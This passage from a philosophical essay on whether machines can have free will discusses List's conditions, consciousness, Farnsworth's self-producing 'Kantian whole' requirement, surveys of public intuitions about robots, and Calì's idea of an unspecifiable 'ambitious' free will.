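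On this theory, an ordinary computer has hardly any consciousness, whatever program it runs, because consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Even a perfect simulation of John's brain would be only an imitation, like the storm. A machine wired more like a brain could run the same program and be conscious and free. The theory is therefore an argument against the usual way of building AI, not against artificial free will itself. It is also highly contested, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

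List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves and functions exactly like a person but experiences nothing, would meet his three conditions. Conversely, a passive "experience machine" might have sensations without choosing or controlling anything. List thinks consciousness and free will usually occur together in animals, but that this isn't part of what free will means. Consciousness would be necessary only if intentional agency required it, as some philosophers believe.

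The zombie example helps List less than it seems to. It shows that his definition doesn't mention consciousness, but someone who thinks free will requires consciousness will reject the definition. Dennett, whose work inspired it, denied that the idea of a zombie makes sense.

Sleepwalkers are a more useful case because they exist. List says judges don't attribute a sleepwalker's actions to free will, and he explains this by the three conditions. But some sleepwalkers walk round furniture, unlock doors or cook, and it is natural to explain this by what they are trying to do. One could argue that they meet the conditions to some extent and lack free will because they aren't conscious. List could answer that they also can't take in new information or weigh one aim against another, so their agency is badly impaired. Both explanations fit, since sleepwalking affects both consciousness and agency.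 A machine that weighed its aims well without any experience would separate the two, but nobody knows how to tell whether a given machine has experience.

### A body that makes itself

The ecologist Keith Farnsworth does not require consciousness. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), he requires that an agent have more than one option it might actually take, predict the results of those options with an internal model of itself, and evaluate them by a goal it generates internally. These requirements resemble McCarthy's definition with some additions. But Farnsworth also thinks that there must be a self to do the determining, and that this self must be a "Kantian whole", whose parts exist by means of the whole and the whole by means of the parts.

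A bacterium is an example of a Kantian whole. Its membrane holds in the chemicals it needs to build proteins, and some of those proteins repair the membrane. A robot's motors and battery don't make each other. In a passage that List quotes, Farnsworth calls this "lack of being a Kantian whole" the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots. He thinks many organisms meet his requirements for free will, including some quite simple ones that can learn.

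The requirement gives a reason to say that a goal belongs to the agent. A bacterium that swims towards sugar helps maintain itself, whereas Voyager gained nothing by finding diamonds. Cochrane's argument that living things have goals of their own relies on the same difference.

It is less clear why an agent must make its own parts. A patient whose heart, lungs and kidneys have failed may depend on machines that other people built and maintain, yet can still freely refuse treatment. Farnsworth could reply that the patient's brain cells still maintain themselves. But suppose surgeons gradually replaced those cells with durable artificial ones that did the same work. If the patient kept making the same decisions for the same reasons, it would be hard to say at which operation they stopped being free.

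An engineer could also attempt self-production. A robot factory that mined its own materials and rebuilt its own machines would come close. A program that repaired its code and earned the money to pay for its servers would be a more doubtful case, since people would still make the servers. Farnsworth's definition is demanding, but it doesn't exclude machines in principle.

### What people think robots lack

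In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall gave ordinary people descriptions of humanoid robots and asked about the robots' sensations, emotions, reasoning, free will and responsibility. Their results suggest that people connect free will with the capacity for conscious emotion more than with mere sensation. One explanation is that things can matter to a being with emotions, so it has something at stake in its choices.

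List cites *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (Astobiza, 2024) and reports that the public's beliefs suggest a broadly negative answer. He also cites Carstensen and colleagues (2025) for the finding that people tend to picture a free choice as a fork in the road. But that paper is titled *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. If most people think that, List's definition matches ordinary opinion about alternatives but not about determinism, and the public disagrees with the majority of philosophers, who are compatibilists.

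Such studies are good evidence of what people mean by "free will", which matters to anyone who wants a definition to capture that meaning. If people mean something that requires emotion, a machine could meet List's three conditions and still lack what they mean, just as the call-blocking app met every written requirement and still let unwanted calls through. Studies can also help predict whom people will blame when a robot causes harm.

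Surveys can't show whether a robot has free will, just as they can't show whether the Earth moves. They don't always show what people think free will requires, either. Someone who finds a robot generally humanlike may credit it with both emotions and free will without thinking that one depends on the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning people to read about a robot with emotions or an otherwise identical robot without them. But a reader who is convinced that no robot could feel anything may not accept the description, and so may judge a different robot from the one described.

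### An ingredient nobody can describe

In *Free will and algorithms*, the philosopher Cristiano Calì thinks that what an implementation lacks may be impossible to specify. He distinguishes a modest, "mechanical" freedom from an "ambitious" free will. Engineers could reproduce the mechanical kind once they knew exactly how the brain works. The ambitious kind, if it exists, is unique to humans and can't be reproduced, because nobody knows what to reproduce. Calì recalls the AI researcher Luca Gambardella saying that engineers could reproduce anything if someone told them what it looked like.

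Calì gives some examples of what machines seem unable to do. A tired chess champion might deliberately play a bad move so that a promising young opponent can win. A person can also decline to act, whereas a machine that makes no choice has crashed. Neither is very hard to reproduce. If a programmer gave a chess program the goal of encouraging beginners, its best move would sometimes be one that loses the game. "Do nothing" can be one of a program's options, as it was in Sanchis's example, and Claude can leave an abusive conversation open. Calì might object that the program loses only because someone gave it a reason to, but the champion also loses for a reason.

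Freedom that did not depend on such reasons would be stranger. Calì quotes the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who imagined installing a "Free Willer" in a person. If this device based its choices on the person's memories, habits or attitudes, the result would be determinism, so it would have to ignore every past influence. Someone with a working Free Willer could not do something because a friend had advised it or because they had promised to. Such a device therefore seems a poor account of what people have that machines lack.

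Perhaps ambitious free will is something else that nobody has yet described. Calì accepts that people who understood freedom might be able to reproduce it in a sophisticated machine, but they might not need to understand it first. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive, and developers train neural networks to do things that nobody can write down as rules. Evolution produced human beings without a definition of free will. A developer might produce free will by accident, though nobody could check whether the machine had it without a description of it.
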